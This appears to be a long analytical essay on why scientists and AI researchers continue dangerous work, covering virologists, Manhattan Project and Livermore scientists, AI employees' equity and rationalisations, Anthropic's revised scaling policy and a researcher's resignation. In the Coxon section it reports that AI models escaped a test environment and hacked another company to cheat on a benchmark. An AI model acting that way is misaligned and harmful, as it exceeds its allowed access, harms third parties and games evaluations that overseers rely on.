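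The fourfold difference is not a reliable measure of how much more strongly rules deter scientists than conscience does. People who answer a questionnaire about burdensome rules are probably those with the most to complain about, and 28 is a very small number. A rule also applies to everyone whose work it covers, whereas a scientist who thinks about misuse may reasonably decide that their own project needs no change. The contrast is still large, and it fits what Gryphon's interviewees said a decade later.

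The 2007 survey also offers a rough test of whether pressure to publish stops scientists from acting on their worries. That pressure is probably greatest in universities, and 12% of academics had changed their work because of concern about misuse, compared with 19% of scientists in industry and 21% in government. But academics were about half as likely as the others to call their research dual-use, and scientists who did so were much more likely to have made a change. The difference in how many called their work dual-use would, by itself, have produced a gap about half as wide. Pressure to publish could account for some of the rest.

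### Rewards for the riskier experiment

Careers influence which experiments scientists do as well as whether they stay in a field. The virologists Gryphon interviewed said they would like to use safer methods where possible. For example, they could study a related virus that infects mice instead of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, or combine a flu virus with a weakened laboratory strain. But researchers often don't know whether results from a weakened virus will hold for the dangerous one. Finding out would take a lot of careful comparison, and scientists told Gryphon that such studies are extremely difficult to fund or publish because nobody considers them ground-breaking.

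Journal reviewers sometimes asked for gain-of-function experiments that the government had paused, which delayed publication. Reviewers usually look for the most convincing evidence without considering safety. A virologist who preferred a safer experiment could therefore do the more dangerous one to get a paper published.

Funders could change this motive without persuading anyone that the field is dangerous. If they paid for studies of how well weakened viruses represent dangerous ones, and journals published the results, virologists would give up less by choosing the safer method.

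### What AI researchers told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has asked AI researchers directly how they can build something they fear. She held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier AI companies, some of them friends or acquaintances. Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her about these conversations in June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

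Sun asked what the researchers would tell a 17-year-old with average grades about preparing for the future. Almost all had no idea, and most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. She said researchers also fairly often put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%. When she asked why they were building it anyway, and whether that felt dissonant, their answers varied.

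Optimism was probably the most common reason. Many researchers thought AI would end disease, make goods far cheaper and free people from demeaning jobs, and that these benefits were worth the risk and disruption. Sun thought they were sincere.

Many also thought that somebody was bound to build superintelligence. Someone at Anthropic might worry about the consequences but expect OpenAI, xAI and Google to carry on if Anthropic stopped. They might then decide that they could at least help make the technology safer and, in Sun's paraphrase, "I might as well get my bag". This reasoning moves from the replaceability argument to the insider argument and then to making money. The money gives the researcher a reason to want both arguments to be sound, though it doesn't affect whether they are.

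Some young workers were afraid of ending up in a "permanent underclass" of people whose labour has lost its value and who own no share of the companies that replaced them. Sun said the phrase is partly a joke and that most people don't literally believe in it. But she had talked to many who chose a job at a frontier company over other work because of this fear. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half the students in the friend's year had decided to finish early to join AI companies and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired.

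A small minority did not mind whether people stayed in charge, or preferred that they didn't. One man at a conference worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still running things. An influential figure told Sun that he cared more about what AI systems would do with one another in a thousand years than about what would happen to people next year. Someone with these views would not regard losing control to AI as a catastrophe, so their low concern does not necessarily mean they think it is unlikely.

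Sun's ranking of these motives is an informed impression that nobody else can check. She found at least some of her interviewees through her own social circle, and researchers who refuse to talk to journalists may think differently. Her question, "why are you doing this?", also sounds like a demand for a justification when someone has just acknowledged that their work might kill everyone, and curing disease is a better justification than wanting to be rich. Money may therefore matter more than her interviewees said, although the promise of secrecy made it easier to admit.

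### Shares worth millions

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each. They also held other equity equivalent to more than 1.1 billion shares. The company had around 5,300 staff.

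Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, values employees' equity at $232 billion in total, or about $44 million each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, similarly puts the average at over $40 million. The typical employee has much less, because several hundred early hires with over $100 million each raise the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people, about half the staff, hold more than $10 million. The median employee therefore has roughly $10 million, still far more than a virologist could expect to earn in a lifetime.

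An employee who cared only about themselves would have almost no reason to give this up for safety, because nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. In the earlier example, one researcher's resignation lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.0019 percentage points. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, the reduction in the researcher's own risk of dying is worth about $250 (0.000019 × $13 million), while the same reduction for all eight billion people is worth about $2 trillion.

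Fear of extinction also does little to reduce the appeal of equity. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe still expects a 90% chance of being alive to spend the money. Anyone who thinks AI will be powerful enough to end humanity probably also thinks it will make its owners extremely rich if things go well. The people most impressed by the technology may therefore give the highest odds of catastrophe and also have the strongest financial reason to join a frontier company. This could explain why some worried people work at these companies, even if they are neither lying about their fears nor deceiving themselves.

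Money does not decide everything, however. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The remaining 20% would still leave them very rich, but people who care only about wealth don't make such pledges. Jacob Coxon also gave up equity when he resigned.

The stock-market listing may provide a better test. If employees had stayed mainly for the money, more of them should leave once they can sell their shares. Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing. Some evidence already weighs against a simple version of the theory that money kept them there. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*), so many of them could presumably have afforded to quit before the listing.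 But their unsold shares could still have given them a reason to stay.

Even mass resignations would be hard to interpret without knowing what people did next. An engineer who leaves Anthropic with $10 million to found another AI company is still doing dangerous work. One who stops working on AI may have been worried for years, or may just want to retire.

### Visas

Foreign researchers can have a further reason to stay. Someone on an employer-sponsored American work visa usually has only a short time after resigning to find another sponsor or leave the country. The companies most willing to sponsor AI researchers may include the frontier companies whose work worries them. A researcher may keep a job they have doubts about because their partner's career and their children's schooling depend on it. Surveys of AI researchers' views on risk have not measured how often this happens.

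Government policy seems able to change scientists' plans quickly. In the spring of 2025, as the government tightened its policies on research funding and international students, a third of young scientists who had intended to pursue academic research changed their minds, according to Harvard's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). Fewer of them also expected to stay in the United States. The survey covered young scientists in general and cannot separate the effects of the two policies, neither of which was based on whether research was dangerous.

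### If funding and status matter more than risk estimates

If researchers' careers depend more on money and standing than on their own estimates of the risk, we can infer little about their beliefs from their decision to stay. They may stay without privately thinking the work is safe or having found a convincing argument for continuing. A company full of people who think AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe might keep recruiting without difficulty.

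In biology, funders may be able to shrink a dangerous field without convincing the people in it, but cutting off money does not remove the most dangerous work first. Scientists told Undark that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. One company that Gryphon heard about halted every study that might look like gain-of-function research, including some that the government had specifically exempted from the pause. After the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, funding also became scarce for scientists who only collect dangerous viruses, according to The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research*.

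Gryphon's interviewees expected a pause to hurt small laboratories most, while large ones with plenty of money and varied projects would survive. Size may have nothing to do with safety, so a pause would not necessarily remove the least careful researchers first. Several postdocs were also thinking of setting up their laboratories abroad, which would move some of the danger to another country without reducing it.

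In AI, by contrast, money gives researchers a reason to work for the companies. A charity or university that wanted to hire worried researchers for independent work could not match $10 million in AI company shares. Sun has seen independent writers and policy specialists leave for AI companies, where she thinks they can no longer be credible critics.

The effect of status is more mixed. Sun said that "doomer" has become an insult among start-up founders and investors, and she thought this discouraged young people from working on safety. Inside the frontier companies, technical safety research is respected, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have spoken about the danger. Many of the best researchers care about safety, so even an executive who doesn't care has a reason to pretend to. That may produce little more than talk, but researchers who are hard to replace could demand more.

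In virology, other people's estimates of danger affected careers by changing who would pay for the work. Critics such as Lipsitch thought the risk was unacceptable and helped persuade the government to act, and the pause then discouraged students who may never have worried about a pandemic themselves. Likewise, an AI researcher's own p(doom) may have less influence on whether they continue than the fears of the investors who fund their company and the legislators who could restrict it.

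## Telling a reason from a rationalisation

If pay, visas and love of the problem keep many researchers in dangerous fields, some of them may have found a moral reason for staying only after they had decided to stay. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone and goes on building it may be in one of three positions:

- They stay because of the reason they give, such as that a careful company makes the race safer.
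- They would stay anyway, and adopted the reason afterwards because it eased their discomfort.
- They don't believe their own warning, and repeat it because it brings them money, attention or influence.

The same person may move between these positions over the years. Outsiders can observe what people do when their reasons stop applying, though not their motives.

### Cognitive dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their conduct. A smoker who learns that smoking kills can relieve this discomfort by quitting, by doubting the evidence, or by finding another reason to smoke, such as keeping their weight down. A virologist who fears causing a pandemic can likewise stop, decide that the laboratory's precautions make the risk negligible, or conclude that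 the research will save more lives than it endangers.

In an experiment published in 1959, Festinger and a colleague had students at Stanford University spend an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. When the students later rated the tasks from −5 to +5, the average was −0.05 among those paid $20 and 1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough for a small lie, while the students paid $1 lacked that excuse and so came to believe what they had said.

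By this logic, an AI engineer with $10 million in shares has less need to change their beliefs than a badly paid postdoc, if the engineer is content to say they do it for the money. Few people would accept money as a reason for risking everyone's life, so the engineer's discomfort may remain.

Festinger's theory is less secure than its fame suggests. In a 2024 replication, 39 laboratories had nearly 5,000 people write essays, and most of these people argued for something they opposed. Doing so moved their opinions towards the position they argued for. The theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse would move further than those who had little choice, but they did not. What people do seems to affect what they believe, but discomfort may not be the cause.

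### Moral disengagement

Albert Bandura argued that people usually hold back from harming others because they would condemn themselves for it, and he listed eight ways they switch off that self-condemnation. Most of the examples below come from nuclear weapons work. Edward Teller's remark is in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019), a collection of quotations, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat described his colleagues in *Rotblat Account*. The examples about weapons designers come from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's research, as he described it in a 2008 radio interview that the magazine Guernica later published in part, and as a reviewer summarised it in MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). The examples of diffusion and of blaming the victim are invented.

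| Mechanism | Example from science |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | Teller said that freedom would be lost if scientists in free countries refused to make weapons |
| Euphemism | Designers never called the thing they were testing a bomb, and spoke of people as "carbonized", not burned |
| Flattering comparison | A nuclear weapons scientist said he could never work on conventional weapons, because that would be immoral |
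| Displacement of responsibility | Most scientists on the atomic bomb project were content to let others decide how to use their work, according to Rotblat |
| Diffusion of responsibility | An engineer reasons that thousands of other people also helped to train the model |
| Disregard of consequences | A scientist who had watched a nuclear explosion remembered it as "interesting" |
| Dehumanisation | Designers came to think of human bodies as components that interact with blast waves and flying glass |
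| Blaming the victim | The head of a laboratory says that an infected technician should have followed the rules |

An honest person with a clear conscience might say any of these things. Teller may have been right about freedom, and scientists on secret projects need code words. Bandura's list describes how a person's conscience could stop working, but using one of these phrases does not prove that this has happened to the speaker.

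A rationalisation can also be a sound argument. A virologist who looks for a defence of the research because they fear losing a grant may find a good one. The motive matters mainly to people who would otherwise take the virologist's word for it. A scientist who considers ten arguments and reports only the one that favours the work may say nothing false, but listeners should check that argument for themselves.

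### When the reason for the bomb disappeared

Someone who works on a weapon only because an enemy is building one should at least reconsider after learning that the enemy has stopped. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, were in this position. Many had fled Europe or had family there, and they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The Italian physicist Emilio Segrè said "We have been too late" when he heard that Hitler was dead.

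Rotblat, who was Polish, had joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with a team from Britain. He wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In an obituary, *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

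Even Rotblat did not act on his reason at once. The profile *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he had seen from the beginning that his presence was not really justified. He kept working, unhappily, because he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

Rotblat learned from conversations before and after he left why others with a social conscience had stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

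Robert Wilson, who ran the laboratory's research division, did have scruples. He had been a pacifist before the war, and in early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, advised him not to hold it, then came and dominated the discussion. Wilson recalled an attendance of about 20 in *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), but between 30 and 50 in the documentary *Day After Trinity*.

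Scientists at Los Alamos discussed why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. He argued that if the bomb was still secret, they would plan the peace without knowing about the most important weapon in the world, so it would be better to demonstrate it first. The group agreed and went back to work.

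When Wilson told this story in 1982, he introduced the argument with the words "We came to the rationalization". The argument had some merit, since the military might well have kept an untested bomb secret after the war. But the deadline that was supposed to justify the scientists' hurry passed on 26 June 1945, when delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter. The scientists carried on, and the first test of the bomb took place on 16 July. The worry about secrecy still applied, but this was the second time that a stated reason had weakened and the work had not slowed.

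Wilson later said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated. Leaving "simply was not in the air", and he knew of nobody who had left. Rotblat had left months earlier. Security officers had accused him of spying, on evidence he easily refuted, and insisted that he tell nobody his real reason for going. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues had no chance to learn from his example.

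Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist at Los Alamos, remembered that "nobody slowed up one little bit" when Germany surrendered. He said they kept going because the machinery of the project had trapped them and they were anxious to see the bomb work, not because of the war with Japan.

These are memories from decades later, and regret about Hiroshima may have distorted them. Scientists who had wanted the bomb for use against both Germany and Japan were also consistent in staying, because they still had one good reason after the other disappeared. The test is fairer to people who have said in advance what would make them stop.

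### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in advance, under that first version, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

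Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

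In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

1. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. By the time longer laboratory trials had finished, more powerful models were available.
2. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness.
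3. One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training its models, as Futurism reported.

Some facts count in the company's favour. It had kept to the old policy when the burden was reasonable, introducing stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025. It also chose not to define the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, saying this would undermine the spirit of the policy. And it had hoped from the start that governments would eventually impose similar rules on everyone, which looked much less likely by 2026.

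Critics replied that Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and that a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses when pausing would hurt the company. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had always hoped such policies would lead to regulation, and that he had written in favour of "escape clauses" in case a less careful company was about to pull ahead. He was also surprised at how few specific examples of broken promises people had given.

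In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. But by Anthropic's own account, this had not happened by February 2026, so the exception does not explain the new policy.

Anthropic changed its promise to pause as it came closer to having to keep it. The change is poor evidence about whether the company was rationalising. It looks like rationalisation, but sincere believers in the insider argument would have done the same, because they think that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone worse. The change is better evidence about how reliable voluntary promises are. Employees who took jobs at Anthropic because it had promised to pause now have to decide whether they would still join without that promise.

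Two conditions in the new policy may be more revealing. Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own as needed until it loses its lead. It makes a similar commitment if all its competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control. In either case Anthropic could no longer argue that rivals would rush ahead, so a refusal to delay would be hard to explain except as a preference for continuing. But the company decides whether the conditions hold, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be sure. It can also rewrite the conditions, and it had issued four further versions of the policy by July 2026.

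### Whether a rival may use the same reason

People who believe a reason justifies their work should accept it from others in the same position. If an engineer at Anthropic is excused because someone else would do the same work, so is an engineer at OpenAI or at a Chinese laboratory that trains equally dangerous models. Someone who accepts this excuse only from friends has another reason for excusing them.

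Elon Musk, who once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", later founded an AI company. The website of the campaigning book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes him as saying in 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not", so he would rather take part than watch. If that is a good reason, every other AI developer can use it too, and Musk cannot criticise them merely for taking part. He also said that even if the outcome were bad, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", which is closer to curiosity than to a justification.

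The insider argument is harder to test in this way, because it depends on the speaker differing from the rival. A careful company can consistently say that it should build AI and a reckless one should not, but nearly everyone thinks they are the careful one. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to the other, or to a third company, as the one that makes restraint pointless. But Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide whether each developer's case for safety, including its own, is good enough. A company that simply assumed it was more careful than its rivals would have less reason to want this.

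Gusterson found nuclear weapons scientists much less even-handed. In a radio interview published by Guernica, he said they uniformly assumed Americans could be trusted with nuclear weapons in a way that other people, especially non-Christians, could not. One well-educated designer told him flatly that the United States had no treaty commitment to end the arms race. Gusterson was so angry that he posted the designer a photocopy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A scientist may have good evidence that one government is more stable than another, but a blanket assumption about nationality or religion is not evidence.

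Virologists could apply the same test to laboratory safety. An American virologist who believes that sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff make an experiment safe should be no more worried about the same experiment in a Chinese laboratory with the same precautions and safety record. If the Chinese laboratory does worry them more, they probably know of ways such precautions fail, and should look for those failures in American laboratories too.

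### Whether the people most involved see less danger

Dissonance theory suggests that people who do dangerous work will come to think it safer than others do, but the evidence is mixed. American life scientists gave similar estimates of misuse whether or not their own experiments were of a worrying kind. Weapons designers fit the theory better. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that Gusterson was surprised to find that they did not fear what they built. But some employees at frontier AI companies give much higher odds of catastrophe than the typical AI researcher does.

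These employees may still be easing their discomfort without lowering their risk estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can keep that estimate and come to believe that their own presence reduces the risk. High estimates therefore do not rule out dissonance.

Selection makes the comparison harder still, because a survey of people in a job misses everyone who left it or refused to join. Suppose a company hires 100 people, half of whom put the risk at 5% and half at 25%, so that the average is 15%. Later, five of the calmer people and 25 of the more worried ones resign. The average among the remaining 70 falls to about 12%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company then recruits 30 safety researchers who put the risk at 30%, the average rises to 17.5%. If all 100 people then talked themselves into cutting their estimates by a fifth, the average would fall to 14%, close to the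 original 15%. An average can therefore stay nearly the same despite both resignations and self-deception.

Gusterson compared three scientists who had watched above-ground nuclear explosions. One was enthusiastic, and another was stunned and had misgivings afterwards. The third had crouched in terror and wet himself. His fear eventually led him to stop working on such weapons, so a survey of the remaining designers would have missed him.

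Selection can also begin before a company exists. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some people in 2015 thought that aligning superintelligence might be as difficult as launching a rocket, and none of them founded OpenAI. The book is by campaigners against building superintelligence, who are not neutral judges of who understood the problem. But it is plausible that people who expect a project to fail seldom found a company to attempt it. If so, the founders' optimism may owe more to selection than to later rationalisation.

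### How Livermore made weapons work feel moral

Gusterson was an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco who had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. He then debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which has designed nuclear weapons since 1952, and was struck by the man's belief that his work was honourable. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to study the laboratory's scientists. He joined their sports teams and went to their churches, but the laboratory's secrecy kept him from observing the design work, so his book relies on interviews, as Yee (1998) points out in a review titled *Nuclear Rites*.

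He had expected to meet conservatives who feared communism. Many fit that description, but others had marched against the Vietnam War or for civil rights, and about three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians. Most saw little conflict between their faith and their work, because they believed the bombs prevented war by frightening both sides and were sure nobody would ever use them. One of them could therefore think it more moral to design a bomb that would destroy a city than to make napalm, which armies actually used.

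Training and routine strengthened this belief. Security checks made new employees feel part of a select group, but also made them wary of doing anything suspect, such as attending a peace meeting. Scientists could not discuss their work at home, so the people closest to them had little chance to question it. One woman learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

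Nuclear tests mattered even more. Designers competed to have their ideas tested, and in the last weeks before a test they might work 70 or 80 hours a week. By the 1980s the explosions were underground, so all they saw was needles flickering on instruments and, a few hours later, a crater. Each success reassured them that competent people could control nuclear weapons, and Gusterson argued that this confidence spread to deterrence as a whole. The tests did not justify that wider confidence, because they showed that the engineering worked but provided no evidence of how frightened leaders would behave in a crisis.

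In a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group quotes, Gusterson wrote that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". Newcomers learn from respected colleagues what to find exciting and what not to dwell on. This differs from cognitive dissonance because they need not feel any discomfort. Donald King, an administrator who left Livermore to join the antinuclear movement, believed that most employees had taken the job for the pay and had never thought much about its morality, in which case they had nothing to rationalise.

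The end of the Cold War was another test of whether weapons scientists' conduct matched their stated reason, deterrence. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the weapons laboratories were unhappy, but they later accepted a permanent ban in return for more money than they had received for testing. They spent it on simulations and on recruiting young designers. They also proposed a new warhead, partly to give those designers practice. Gusterson told MIT News that the scientists' greatest fear was disappearing as a community. Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the case for deterrence remained, but by then the laboratories were also looking for work to keep their designers busy.

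### The case that the warnings are marketing

Some people think AI companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep-learning research team, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that large companies have used fear to push for regulation that would burden their competitors, especially those that release their models openly. Investors may conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also attract attention easily and let a company present itself as the safe alternative.

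Ng does not think that everyone who does this is lying. He has watched people start with mild warnings, receive praise and attention, and become more alarmist. Having committed themselves in public, they feel obliged to stay consistent. This self-deception would raise researchers' estimates of the danger, whereas the kind critics usually suspect would lower them. Ng also admits that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives, and declares that he strongly supports open-source AI, which the regulations he opposes could restrict.

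The history of the warnings counts against the theory that companies invented them to sell products. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, and that people were using the term "p(doom)" by about 2010, when there was nothing to sell. These early dates do not prove that today's executives are sincere. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the danger is real, suggests that by 2015 an executive could probably raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders by calling AI a threat to the world.

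Anonymous surveys are stronger evidence, because academics with no company to promote also report a substantial chance of catastrophe, and gain nothing by saying so. If the warnings were mainly publicity, insiders should also sound more frightened in public than in private, but Jacob Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers sound more frightened in private. Coxon gave up equity when he resigned, so he is unlikely to have been advertising his former employer. A company that wanted to look like the safe alternative would also be unlikely to choose, as publicity, Evan Hubinger's statement that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

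Profit could still affect which warnings the public hears. A company can sincerely believe that its technology is dangerous and also notice that saying so impresses investors. It may then publicise its employees' most quotable warnings, or ask for the regulations that would hurt it least. That would justify examining its proposals closely, but not concluding that its researchers are pretending to be worried.

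In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also suggest that some executives and researchers may accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting to die. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in that remark, and doubt that he was picturing his friends' deaths. They are guessing about his state of mind, and people can joke about things that truly frighten them. But if they are right about even some researchers, those researchers may sincerely estimate a 10% risk and still continue their work, much as many smokers keep smoking though they know it kills.

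## Researchers who gave up the work

Some researchers act on their fears. Jacob Coxon left a frontier AI company in September 2026 because he thought the industry might kill everyone. Many of his colleagues shared his fears and stayed, so fear alone does not explain why he left. In December 2024 a group of biologists asked that nobody ever make a kind of bacterium that at least one of them had been working towards.

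### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who is British, was 27 when he resigned. He had known the argument that AI could end humanity since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he studied mathematics at Cambridge, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety. At both companies he did capabilities research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of text and other data, and this work contributed directly to the systems he came to fear.

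On 8 September 2026, after four months at Anthropic, he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems, and OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a benchmark.

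When TIME asked Coxon whether he regretted his earlier work, he said "Definitely," but added that the world had looked very different three years before. He seems to have relied on something like one of the reasons on Daniel Eth's list, that AGI is far enough away to keep working for now, and he stopped when he no longer believed it. He also said that it takes time to absorb emotionally that the whole thing may go wrong. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that a researcher can accept the arguments for years without really expecting to die.

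Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was narrower than his posts suggested. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that he called the company "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. He objected to the race among AI companies. He expected a company under enough pressure to eventually skip steps in overseeing its models, even if its staff were sincere.

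### What he gave up

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning before any of it vested (became his to keep). New employees' first shares vest after six months, and he left two months short of that, he told Axios' *Scoop*. His would have vested in early November.

He still has equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing at a reported value of more than $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). So although he can truthfully say that he has nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, he still has a financial interest in the industry. That interest would be a poor motive for accusing OpenAI of recklessness, since the accusation could just as easily lower the value of his shares. But his shares and salary from OpenAI may have helped him afford to leave Anthropic.

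### Why colleagues with the same fears stayed

Before resigning, Coxon talked to many colleagues and found that they broadly agreed the industry's course was dangerous. He said many people stayed at OpenAI because they had not grasped what was at stake, and more of them than at Anthropic were there just for the money. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but stayed because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence first.

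He also told TIME about a mood of fatalism among colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. Fatalism is a weaker reason to continue than the insider argument, because a fatalist doesn't expect their company's success to improve the outcome. A fatalist who does safety work may still reduce the danger slightly, but one who does capabilities work has only the replaceability argument.

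Coxon is a single witness who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said that OpenAI's culture made it hard to tell what its executives believed. But several people who stayed at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, confirmed part of his account. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

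Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, many of the most concerned people still work at these companies. Senior staff tend to own the most shares and have the most influence over the company's decisions, and either could be a reason to stay.

Coxon worked on making pretraining more effective, while Hubinger, Marks and Benton, the colleagues who backed him, all do safety research. They can each believe that their own work reduces the risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Someone improving pretraining cannot easily believe that about their own work. This difference can't fully explain why he left and they stayed, since most capabilities researchers also stayed, and Coxon could have tried to move into safety work. By the time he left, he had decided that no company could be trusted to develop AI that outperforms people at a broad range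 of tasks.

He also disagreed with many colleagues about whether the race was inevitable. In his resignation posts, which Mathrubhumi prints in full, he said he was optimistic about coordination and thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He argued that a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists before it tries to solve alignment at speed. He told Axios that people sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pushing ahead.

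This disagreement over whether a general slowdown is possible could matter more than any difference in p(doom). In the earlier example of a careful company and its rival, the careful company did no good by joining the race if doing so removed even a 6% chance of everyone going slowly. Two researchers who both put the risk of extinction at 20% could therefore disagree about whether to stay if one thinks a general slowdown is impossible and the other gives it a 10% chance.

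### Other departures from AI companies

Most of the well-known people who left frontier companies with a warning had not been doing capabilities research.

| Who left, and when | Work they left | Reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI, 2021 | Alignment | Wanted to do more theoretical research | Ran a non-profit alignment group, and joined OpenAI's board in 2026 |
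| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Governance | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Alignment | The company put products ahead of safety | Alignment work at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards against misuse | Gave no specific reason, but wrote of a "world in peril" | Planned to write and study poetry |
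| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining | The race to superintelligence | Planned to write independent commentary |

Christiano said he left OpenAI because he wanted to work on conceptual questions and OpenAI was not the best place for it. He was also afraid of AI, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover in which most people die at 10–20% (Fortune, 2023), but he did not give this as his reason for leaving. A researcher who thinks the risk is high and resigns has not necessarily resigned because of it.

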